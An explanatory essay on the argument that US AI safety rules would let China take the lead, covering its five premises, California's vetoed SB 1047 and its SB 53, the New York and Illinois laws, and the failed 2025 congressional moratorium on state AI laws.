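# The China race argument as an obstacle to binding domestic AI rules

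## The argument that AI rules would hand China the lead

Opponents of binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States often argue that such rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, and so let China take the lead. This is the China race argument. Executives and officials have used it since the late 2010s, at first mainly against antitrust and privacy bills and now mostly against safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026), a guide to the debate for The Washington Post, puts it first among the arguments against regulation.

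President Donald Trump made the argument on 18 November 2025 in a post calling for one federal standard in place of fifty state ones: "If we don't, then China will easily catch us in the AI race." Axios reported in *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was then trying to add a ban on state AI rules to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill to which Congress often attaches other measures. The administration repeated Trump's words the next month in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

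In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model called R1 on the day that Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said Trump was right because the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the argument from May 2026, quotes the remark. In Douthat's May 2025 interview in Rome, *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, Vice President Vance did not know whether the US government could pause a dangerous AI program, partly because China might not pause too. Phillips quotes a joke by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas: "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots."

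### Terms

Most of the present dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because "most capable" is too vague for a law, legislators often define these models by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a copy, so a country can lose part of its lead through theft or open publication of the weights as well as through slow research.

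A binding rule places a legal duty on a company and enforces it with a penalty or court order. A company that promises to test its models has made a voluntary commitment, which it can withdraw. A unilateral rule is one that a country adopts without a matching commitment from its rivals. Preemption, which Scalise sought, means that federal law displaces state law. An export control requires a company to get a government license before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad.

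### The five premises

None of the remarks above is a complete argument. Filled in, the race argument has five premises, and all of them have to hold for the particular rule under discussion:

1. Leading in AI matters greatly.
2. The lead is small enough to lose.
3. The rule would slow domestic developers noticeably.
4. China would not slow in step.
5. The loss from falling behind outweighs the harm that the rule would prevent.

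People have very different reasons for thinking the lead in AI matters. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the national security consultancy American Global Strategies, makes the case on industrial grounds, arguing that AI is becoming part of the technological base on which economic and military power depend. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger view, which it calls the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI systems to take over most AI research. Progress would then compound, and whoever got there first would pull further ahead each month. The leader could use that lead to develop new weapons, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defenses good enough to undo nuclear deterrence.

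That reasoning assumes that the winner can control what it has built, though people who use it often leave this unstated. Amadori and colleagues use this assumption to distinguish the dominance doctrine from an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect nobody to keep control of such a system and so see no benefit in coming first. A third camp expects AI to replace a great deal of human labor without upsetting the military balance, which would make a lead in AI worth roughly as much as a lead in another important industry.

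Whether a rule would lose the United States its lead depends on the size of the lead and on what counts as losing it. Suppose American developers are L months ahead, a rule delays them by d months over some period, and Chinese developers lose c months over the same period. The lead afterwards is L − (d − c). If, for illustration, L were nine, d two and c zero, the United States would still be seven months ahead. Someone making the race argument would have to show that the delay is longer than two months, that it accumulates year after year, or that a seven-month lead is materially worse than a nine-month one. Believers in the dominance doctrine make the last claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues cite, wrote that if AI research sped up abruptly "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

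Whether a rule would delay AI developers depends on what it requires. A duty to publish a safety plan and a duty to wait for a license before training a model could impose very different burdens, and the burden of either is only what it adds to the precautions a developer would have taken anyway. People who make the China argument tend to speak of regulation more generally. American Global Strategies names overregulation as one of the chief obstacles to American leadership, and the White House fact sheet cites more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, a figure that counts proposals rather than laws in force.

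On China, the fact sheet refers to "restrictions that their international competitors do not face". This supports the argument only if Chinese developers are free of comparable burdens and Beijing would be unwilling to add more if Washington moved first. Chinese developers do have binding rules of their own. The argument also depends on how they make progress. If they advance partly by learning from American models, slowing American developers slows them too, and c is not zero even if China's government does nothing.

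The final premise is that the added risk of China leading outweighs the harm the rule would prevent. People usually skip this comparison. It requires estimating how much the rule raises the chance that China leads and how much it lowers the chance of some other harm, then multiplying each change by how bad that outcome would be. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation that Transformer quotes, called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. A reader who thought the greatest risk was losing control of the technology could accept all of Andreessen's other premises and still support the rule.

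Someone can accept that the United States is racing China and still reject the argument that AI rules would hand China the lead. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia takes this position in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, just after winning reelection in November 2026, told Gioino (2026) that the country should race China and regulate frontier models as it regulates nuclear weapons and airplanes, as reported in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*.

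### What the argument is aimed at

In its broadest form, the race argument counts against any binding rule, because complying with a rule takes time that a developer could spend on other work. Phillips reports that Republican lawmakers generally want AI companies to regulate themselves, which fits this form, although some of them have reasons unrelated to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson, for example, distrusts legislatures' habit of trying to "cover things up with red tape". Vance's speech at a summit in Paris in February 2025 comes close to the broad form, but he criticized "excessive regulation", according to the Los Angeles Times in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), and that wording leaves room for some regulation.

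Others object only to strict rules. Senate Majority Leader John Thune told reporters in September 2026 that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (Deseret News, *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, 2026). Thune accepts some rules but treats the lead as a limit on how far they may go.

Trump's November 2025 post objects instead to the variety of state rules. Read literally, the post is compatible with either a federal standard stricter than any state's or preemption of state rules with almost no federal standard to replace them. A bill's effect depends heavily on which of the two it contains.

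Finally, some people would accept even demanding rules, but only if China adopted them too. Vance's doubt about a pause leans this way. In September 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on the development, testing and use of frontier models, as the Senate Commerce Committee announced in *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Calling for an agreement becomes a form of the race argument only when someone refuses to legislate until one exists. Some security scholars oppose such an agreement, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) do in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Anyone who shares their view and also insists that rules wait for China has ruled out binding rules.

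### The political claim

The race argument is about whether a rule is a good idea. People often pair it with a separate prediction that legislatures cannot pass binding rules without China, because lawmakers accept the race argument. This prediction could be correct even if all five premises of the race argument were false, as long as enough lawmakers believed them. It could also be wrong even if the premises were all true, since legislators might pass the rule anyway because they feared the technology or because voters wanted it.

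The claim that AI rules would hand China the lead and the political claim that this argument blocks such rules need different evidence. Measurements of the American lead, or of the hours that engineers spend on compliance, bear only on the first. A law that passes with no Chinese counterpart is direct evidence against the political claim. A bill that fails supports that claim only if the race argument helped to defeat it, and bills fail for many reasons. Fear of China also does not always push lawmakers away from regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about Washington, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," which could apply to a safety bill.

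### From antitrust to AI safety

Transformer dates the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to Congress in April 2018, a press photographer took a picture of his notes. They included an answer in case a senator proposed splitting the company, "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Zuckerberg also warned senators that if American firms had too little freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition, they would fall behind Chinese ones.

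The AI Now Institute, a research group that favors much tighter control of large technology companies, collected many examples of this argument in *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* (2023). In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, argued in a paper that a set of antitrust bills would endanger national security. It objected, among other things, that new limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals, the same premise that the China argument applies to AI rules. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter making a similar case, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that large technology companies funded or were linked to. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce invoked the race with China in the debate over a federal privacy bill.

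The Institute argues more broadly that a scattered talking point became institutionalized. Congress had created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. When the commission closed in 2021, its leaders founded a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI. The Institute also reports evidence that complicates its thesis. Schmidt's commission called the concentration of the AI industry in a few firms a threat to American competitiveness, and President Biden argued in his 2021 order on competition that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. The Institute shows convincingly who made the argument and who paid them, but it is harder to establish from statements and affiliations that the argument stopped the antitrust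 and privacy bills.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped their statements into recurring themes. Industry witnesses often expressed three beliefs that senators also took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it on behalf of American values and interests. Leach calls the third belief AI nationalism.

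The race argument draws on all three, though the hearings contain few blunt statements of it. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, asked senators to balance security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Senator Chris Coons of Delaware worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party, and wanted AI that strengthened open societies. Rijul Gupta, an executive at DeepMedia, instead cited China as the example of heavy state regulation that America should avoid. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the subcommittee, made a claim similar to the political one when he said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", but the reason given was a commercial gold rush, not China.

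Leach's study is good evidence that participants raised these ideas, but weaker evidence of how far the ideas dominated the discussion, because it gives representative quotations rather than counts. It classifies ten of sixteen participants as industry, which is hard to reconcile with the total of 21 witnesses. Its appendix also labels Yoshua Bengio as partly industry, although he is a professor who had signed a public call for a six-month pause.

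By the time of the hearings, the rivalry with China was already prompting government action as well as arguments against such action. In October 2022, as Transformer recounts, the Biden administration put broad export controls on China's access to advanced chips. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from June 2025, describes a wider turn toward public investment, subsidies and export controls, and traces several core measures to the Biden years. The Institute still thinks the race shields AI companies from regulation by making any call for accountability look like harm to the nation. But controls on chip exports closed off a large market for hardware companies, and Nvidia and Oracle objected strongly.

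Many people who make the race argument plainly believe it, and Transformer, which is hostile to the argument, grants that some have legitimate concerns. Some also benefit from it financially. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells data and software for AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on military AI, and Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Aschenbrenner wrote an essay on beating China to advanced AI, then started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Critics of the argument also have funders. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also supported two of the research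 organizations that, by its account, helped shape the Biden administration's strategy of denying China advanced chips.

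## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and the law it passed in 2025

California's legislature has twice passed binding rules for frontier developers, and both times companies warned about China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. According to Newsom, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, so the state's rules affect much of the American industry.

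### What the two bills required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered models made by spending over $10 million to fine-tune one of these (train it further). Before training began, developers would have had to protect the model against hackers, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test it for dangers.

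The bill's central duty was for developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm, the developer could not release it or use it for much besides testing. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

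SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. The signed text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including testing, security and decisions about release, but sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

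| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general bar |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
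| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Largest civil penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Damages for harm | Attorney general could sue for them | No new liability |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to publish a framework. But under SB 53 the attorney general can seek a fine for a late report, or because a company ignored its own framework, even if nobody was harmed. SB 1047 allowed its large fines only where a violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or had put the public in imminent danger.

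Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to test their models and publish safety plans. SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued in the weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Under the law, a developer can no longer publish a safety plan and quietly drop it, though it can still choose a modest one.

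### Who raised China against SB 1047

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made the argument early. It told Wiener on 2 August that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models and that this was "the worst time" to add burdens (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). This asserts one of the five premises, that the lead is small enough to lose.

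On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto the bill, an unusual step for federal lawmakers. The passages that Roll Call (2024) quoted concern open-source software, which anyone can copy and modify, and whose developers cannot control what users do with it. Four days later two of the eight raised China in a letter to the speaker of the state assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that the United States was ahead of China but could lose its lead, and that "great care must be taken to avoid damaging innovation in America". This came near the end of a long letter that was mostly about the immaturity of safety science, the harm to open-source developers and the advantage the bill might give large companies. Zoe Lofgren had also written to Wiener on her own on 7 August, in a letter posted by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She warned about American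 competitiveness but did not mention China.

OpenAI (2024) cited China to argue for federal rather than state rules, telling Wiener in a letter on 21 August that a clear federal framework "would help the U.S. maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China". Taken literally, this is compatible with a federal law stricter than SB 1047. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a little unfair, since OpenAI had objected to state officials enforcing rules on weapons risks, but OpenAI did not explain in the letter which of the bill's duties would slow it down or by how much.

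The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, of Khosla Ventures, was blunter in a September op-ed for The Sacramento Bee, *How a California bill could have national implications in US' tech race*. He called more advanced AI in Chinese hands "a substantially larger risk" than "the small probabilities of sentient AI". This is an unusually direct statement of the fifth premise, that losing the lead would be worse than the harm a rule prevents. But sentience is the wrong comparison, because SB 1047 was about weapons, cyberattacks and models committing what would be crimes if a human did them, none of which requires a sentient machine. Khosla also did not estimate how much the bill would change the odds of either danger.

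Eight days before the veto, Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group, wrote in the op-ed *States Play a Critical Role in America's AI Success* (2024) that California's overreach "risks handing China an advantage in the global tech race". He argued that heavy liability would deter developers and uncertainty would deter investors. Two trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association, told Newsom in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would weaken national security and direct users to "less safe foreign models".

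Several of these opponents treated California's lead and America's lead as the same thing. They warned that developers would leave the state. That could hurt California badly, but a company that moves from San Francisco to Austin is still American, and the move helps China only if the disruption slows the company's research. Andreessen Horowitz listed China among the places that might gain developers, but it didn't name any company that was considering a move there.

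Kelly also accused China of stealing $500 billion in technology and trade secrets from the United States each year. If theft is anywhere near that serious, parts of SB 1047 would have helped to protect the American lead. The bill would have required safeguards suited to the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-resourced attackers such as state-backed hackers. Developers would also have had to report stolen weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but they must report a theft to California only if it results in death or bodily injury, even if a foreign government is responsible.

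Many opponents never mentioned China. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto on behalf of small businesses and open-source developers, and complained that the bill duplicated federal work. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups cited Europe as a warning, arguing that its technology rules had held its companies back. The companies that the bill would regulate were divided. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) reports that Anthropic did so after suggesting amendments, some of which Wiener accepted, and that it doubted the market or Congress would deal with catastrophic risks in time. A frontier developer would probably not have supported the bill if it expected the bill to make it lose the race.

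### Newsom's reasons for the veto

China does not appear in Newsom's veto message, and the word "race" appears once, referring to governments racing to regulate a young technology. Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He argued that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and did not rest on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

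In his veto message, Newsom warned that the bill might curtail innovation and praised California's lead in the industry. Those remarks could reflect worry about China or about the state's tax revenue. However, he disagreed with OpenAI on the point it had pressed hardest, rejecting the view that California has no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress does not act.

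Few people who followed the bill believed that Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were the real ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that weeks earlier Newsom had worried about a "chilling effect" on small developers, and was now faulting the bill for leaving small models out. Mowshowitz thought the real causes were some mix of concern for the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. SB 53 gives this suspicion some support, because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047 and puts its main duties only on companies with large revenues. If focusing on the biggest models had been enough reason to veto SB 1047, Newsom would have had reason to veto SB 53 too.

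The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, which favors regulation, credits the veto to the letter from the eight House members: "Bad faith or not, it worked." The letter's timing doesn't show that it caused the veto, since Newsom received other letters that summer too. Tech Policy Press claims only that opposition from Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and other federal officials hurt the bill's prospects. Even if the members of Congress persuaded Newsom, most of what they wrote was about open source and weak evidence rather than China.

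### What had changed by September 2025

SB 53 requires much less than the vetoed bill. It left out the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the annual audits and the liability for harm. An earlier draft appears to have included audits, since a summary on the bill tracker LegiPlex describes yearly ones by independent third parties. The California Legislature's analysis of amendments from 5 September describes published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. The signed law has no audit requirement.

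Newsom also had the study that SB 1047 had lacked. After the veto, he commissioned it from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Their final report, published in June 2025, did not endorse any bill, but it recommended an approach of "trust, but verify". It also found more evidence that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and more reason to worry about losing control of them. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 as a threat to innovation and open-source development, and she led a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Her role made it harder to dismiss the report as the work of SB 1047's supporters.

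OpenAI brought up China again while SB 53 was pending. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told Newsom that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would gain if their American competitors faced inconsistent standards. He asked Newsom to imagine California burdening its aerospace companies during the space race. Instead of asking for a veto, though, he proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

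OpenAI got a small part of this. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may approve a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's, and developers can then follow it instead. Neither the European code nor an agreement with CAISI counts. OpenAI also fought some of the bill's supporters directly. The New Republic reported that the company subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, for all documents about SB 53.

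The argument for leaving AI regulation to the federal government had meanwhile become less convincing. In 2024 opponents of the California bill could point to President Biden's executive order on AI and to a new federal safety institute. Lofgren and Eshoo had asked California to defer to Congress, and OpenAI had listed the executive order among its reasons for preferring federal regulation. By September 2025 Trump had revoked the order and Congress had passed no comprehensive law. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) cites the absence of a federal framework and of national safety standards. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) refers more sharply to "the failure of the federal government" to enact a sensible policy.

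The signing message does not mention China either, but some supporters of SB 53 cited the race as a reason to pass it. Bruce Reed, head of AI at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that to win the race, Americans needed to know that AI was safe. The state senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

### New York and Illinois

Other states followed while the Trump administration used the race argument against laws like SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which was SB 1047's deadline rather than SB 53's. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers.

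Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it too takes effect at the start of 2027. The law resembles those in California and New York but requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Independent audits were one of the main duties in SB 1047 that California left out of SB 53.

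### Whether the argument failed or thinned the rules

The political claim has been a poor predictor of what state legislatures do. Three large states have imposed binding rules on frontier developers without any matching commitment from China. Even SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, passed both houses of California's legislature after weeks of warnings about the American lead.

However, these laws are a weak test of how well the argument would work against a burdensome rule. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks. Lawmakers have little reason to fear that the country will lose its lead if a law only makes companies keep doing roughly what they already do.

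The duties missing from SB 53 are largely the ones that opponents of SB 1047 had attacked, but this does not show that the race argument was why they were left out, because those opponents had other complaints about each of them. Lofgren's August letter, for instance, said that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off, and that auditable safety standards did not yet exist. SB 1047 had also been getting weaker before the veto for reasons that had little to do with China. Kohler lists amendments that removed criminal penalties for perjury, replaced a duty of "reasonable assurance" with one of "reasonable care", and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred.

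The duties California dropped also suggest that fear of China was not the main motive. Lawmakers worried chiefly about losing the lead to Beijing would have had good reason to keep the duty to report stolen weights. A general wish to spare the industry cost and legal risk explains the changes better. The race argument probably strengthened that wish, but nothing in the letters, the veto message or the signing message shows that it decided the fate of any particular duty. Illinois's audits suggest that at least one of those duties was politically possible two years later, while the race continued.

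## Attempts to block state AI laws in the name of competing with China

While California was debating SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to stop every state from enforcing laws like it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of President Trump's budget bill, without adding federal rules to replace them. The moratorium would have barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted in Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

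### Tying the ban to broadband money

This budget bill needed only 50 Senate votes to advance instead of the usual 60, but each provision had to affect the federal budget directly, and a plain ban on state laws might not have qualified. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on funding. The Texas Tribune reported that states could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years.

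The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on budget rules, accepted this version. "The issue is settled," Cruz said in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI Provision*, a collection of endorsements from the Senate Commerce Committee. But Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a loophole endangered all $42 billion of federal broadband money, which rural areas badly wanted. The committee called the new program optional. Axios judged that the link to broadband backfired because it drew more scrutiny and gave opponents something concrete to warn governors about.

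### The race argument for the moratorium

Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium was voting "to give a massive gift to communist China". He said losing the race would give China "the dominant economic position for the next generation". As evidence, he cited the early internet, when President Clinton chose light regulation, Europe chose heavy regulation, and American companies pulled ahead. But the two economies differed in many other ways, and Cruz did not estimate how much any state AI law would slow American developers.

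Doug Kelly's American Edge Project, which Meta backs, told The Texas Tribune that the country was in a race with China and that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Sam Altman of OpenAI had made a narrower point at a hearing in May, telling Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company would comply with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). One strict federal law would answer this objection, as it would the one in OpenAI's letter on SB 1047.

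Many businesses that supported the moratorium cared more about the number of state rules than about China. The Senate Commerce Committee introduced its collection of endorsements by saying that the provision "helps the U.S. beat China in the AI race". Of the eleven supporters it quoted, only the American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, mentioned China by name. Five others referred to American leadership or competitiveness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce talked about small businesses that could not afford to follow conflicting rules.

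### How the compromise collapsed

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the Republican opposition. Tennessee, home to the country music industry, had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Cruz insisted that this law was safe because the moratorium exempted laws of general application. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, thought the definitions were too broad to guarantee that. He opposed the moratorium even though he acknowledged the risks of "overregulation at home and competition from China."

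Other Republicans objected on behalf of the states. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she could not "imagine destroying federalism" for ten years. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led a protest letter from a majority of Republican governors. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said the measure would stop the state from enforcing its protections against AI-generated child pornography. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

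In late June, Cruz and Blackburn compromised on a five-year pause with exemptions for laws protecting children and artists. Critics noticed that states could still lose the power to enforce a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the evening of 30 June and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her warning that the provision's language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

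Cruz then withdrew the compromise and said that China, Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader were among those who had "hated the moratorium". He did not list the Republican governors. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Cruz in the majority. The only senator to vote against removing it was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole.

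### What the vote does and does not show

The margin of the vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media said that it had looked as if it might survive hours earlier, and Cruz believed that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. The Texas Tribune had counted most of the Senate's 47 Democrats and four outspoken Republicans against the measure, which suggests that a contested vote would have been close. Once the compromise collapsed, its supporters had little reason to oppose their own governors over a measure that was going to fail.

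Even so, the outcome is evidence against the political claim that lawmakers' fear of losing to China settles such questions. Cruz had put the race argument bluntly to Republican senators, with the White House on his side, but it did not keep enough of them united. Skrmetti's reply suggests why. Someone can worry about China and still think that protecting children or musicians matters more, or doubt that these laws affect the race.

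However, the senators were voting on whether to block state laws, most of which had little to do with frontier models. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and seventeen had restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. A senator could defend all of these and still oppose a law like SB 1047. John Cornyn of Texas, for instance, worried about what the moratorium would do to his state's new AI law but was reluctant to impose any federal regulation. Blackburn wanted states to keep their powers only until Congress passed its own laws on child safety and privacy.

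### Past preemption came with federal rules

Congress has often displaced state law on a new technology, but Fu and Phillips-Robins found that it typically wrote a federal rule at the same time. After fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft, which followed separate flight rules, Congress created a federal aviation agency in 1958 with authority over all airspace. Car makers opposed California's first emissions limits in the early 1960s, then asked for national standards when New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits too. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and overrode the states' rules two years later, though it let California seek permission to keep its own. Food manufacturers got uniform labels after many states proposed labeling bills in the late 1980s, but the federal rules were tough and states could enforce them.

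These laws passed because each side got something. Companies accepted a federal duty to avoid a growing number of state ones, and advocates of regulation got a rule that covered the whole country. The 2025 moratorium offered those advocates nothing, which helps explain why it had so little support outside the industry.

The House moratorium would have left AI developers with neither state AI rules nor new federal ones. Two earlier preemption laws also reduced regulation, but they left companies subject to federal rules. In 1978 Congress loosened federal control of airlines and barred states from regulating their rates, routes and services, but airlines still had to follow federal safety rules. In 2016, less than a month after Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a law replacing it with a far weaker federal standard, which food companies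 still had to meet.

It might also have failed in court. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private actors there. Cruz's version was less vulnerable to this objection, since a state could in principle refuse the money and keep its laws.

### The cost of fifty sets of rules

Supporters of preemption reasonably complain that differing state AI laws are hard to comply with. *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, a July 2025 essay from the free-market think tank R Street, cites more than 1,000 pending AI bills, as the White House does, and a survey of state proposals that found 57 definitions of "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision system". A startup that sells hiring software nationwide could need legal advice just to learn which laws cover it.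 R Street also argues that a few large Democratic states would set the rules for everyone. Even Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, on signing the state's AI Act in 2024, warned that it would "create a complex compliance regime" and asked Congress for a national law.

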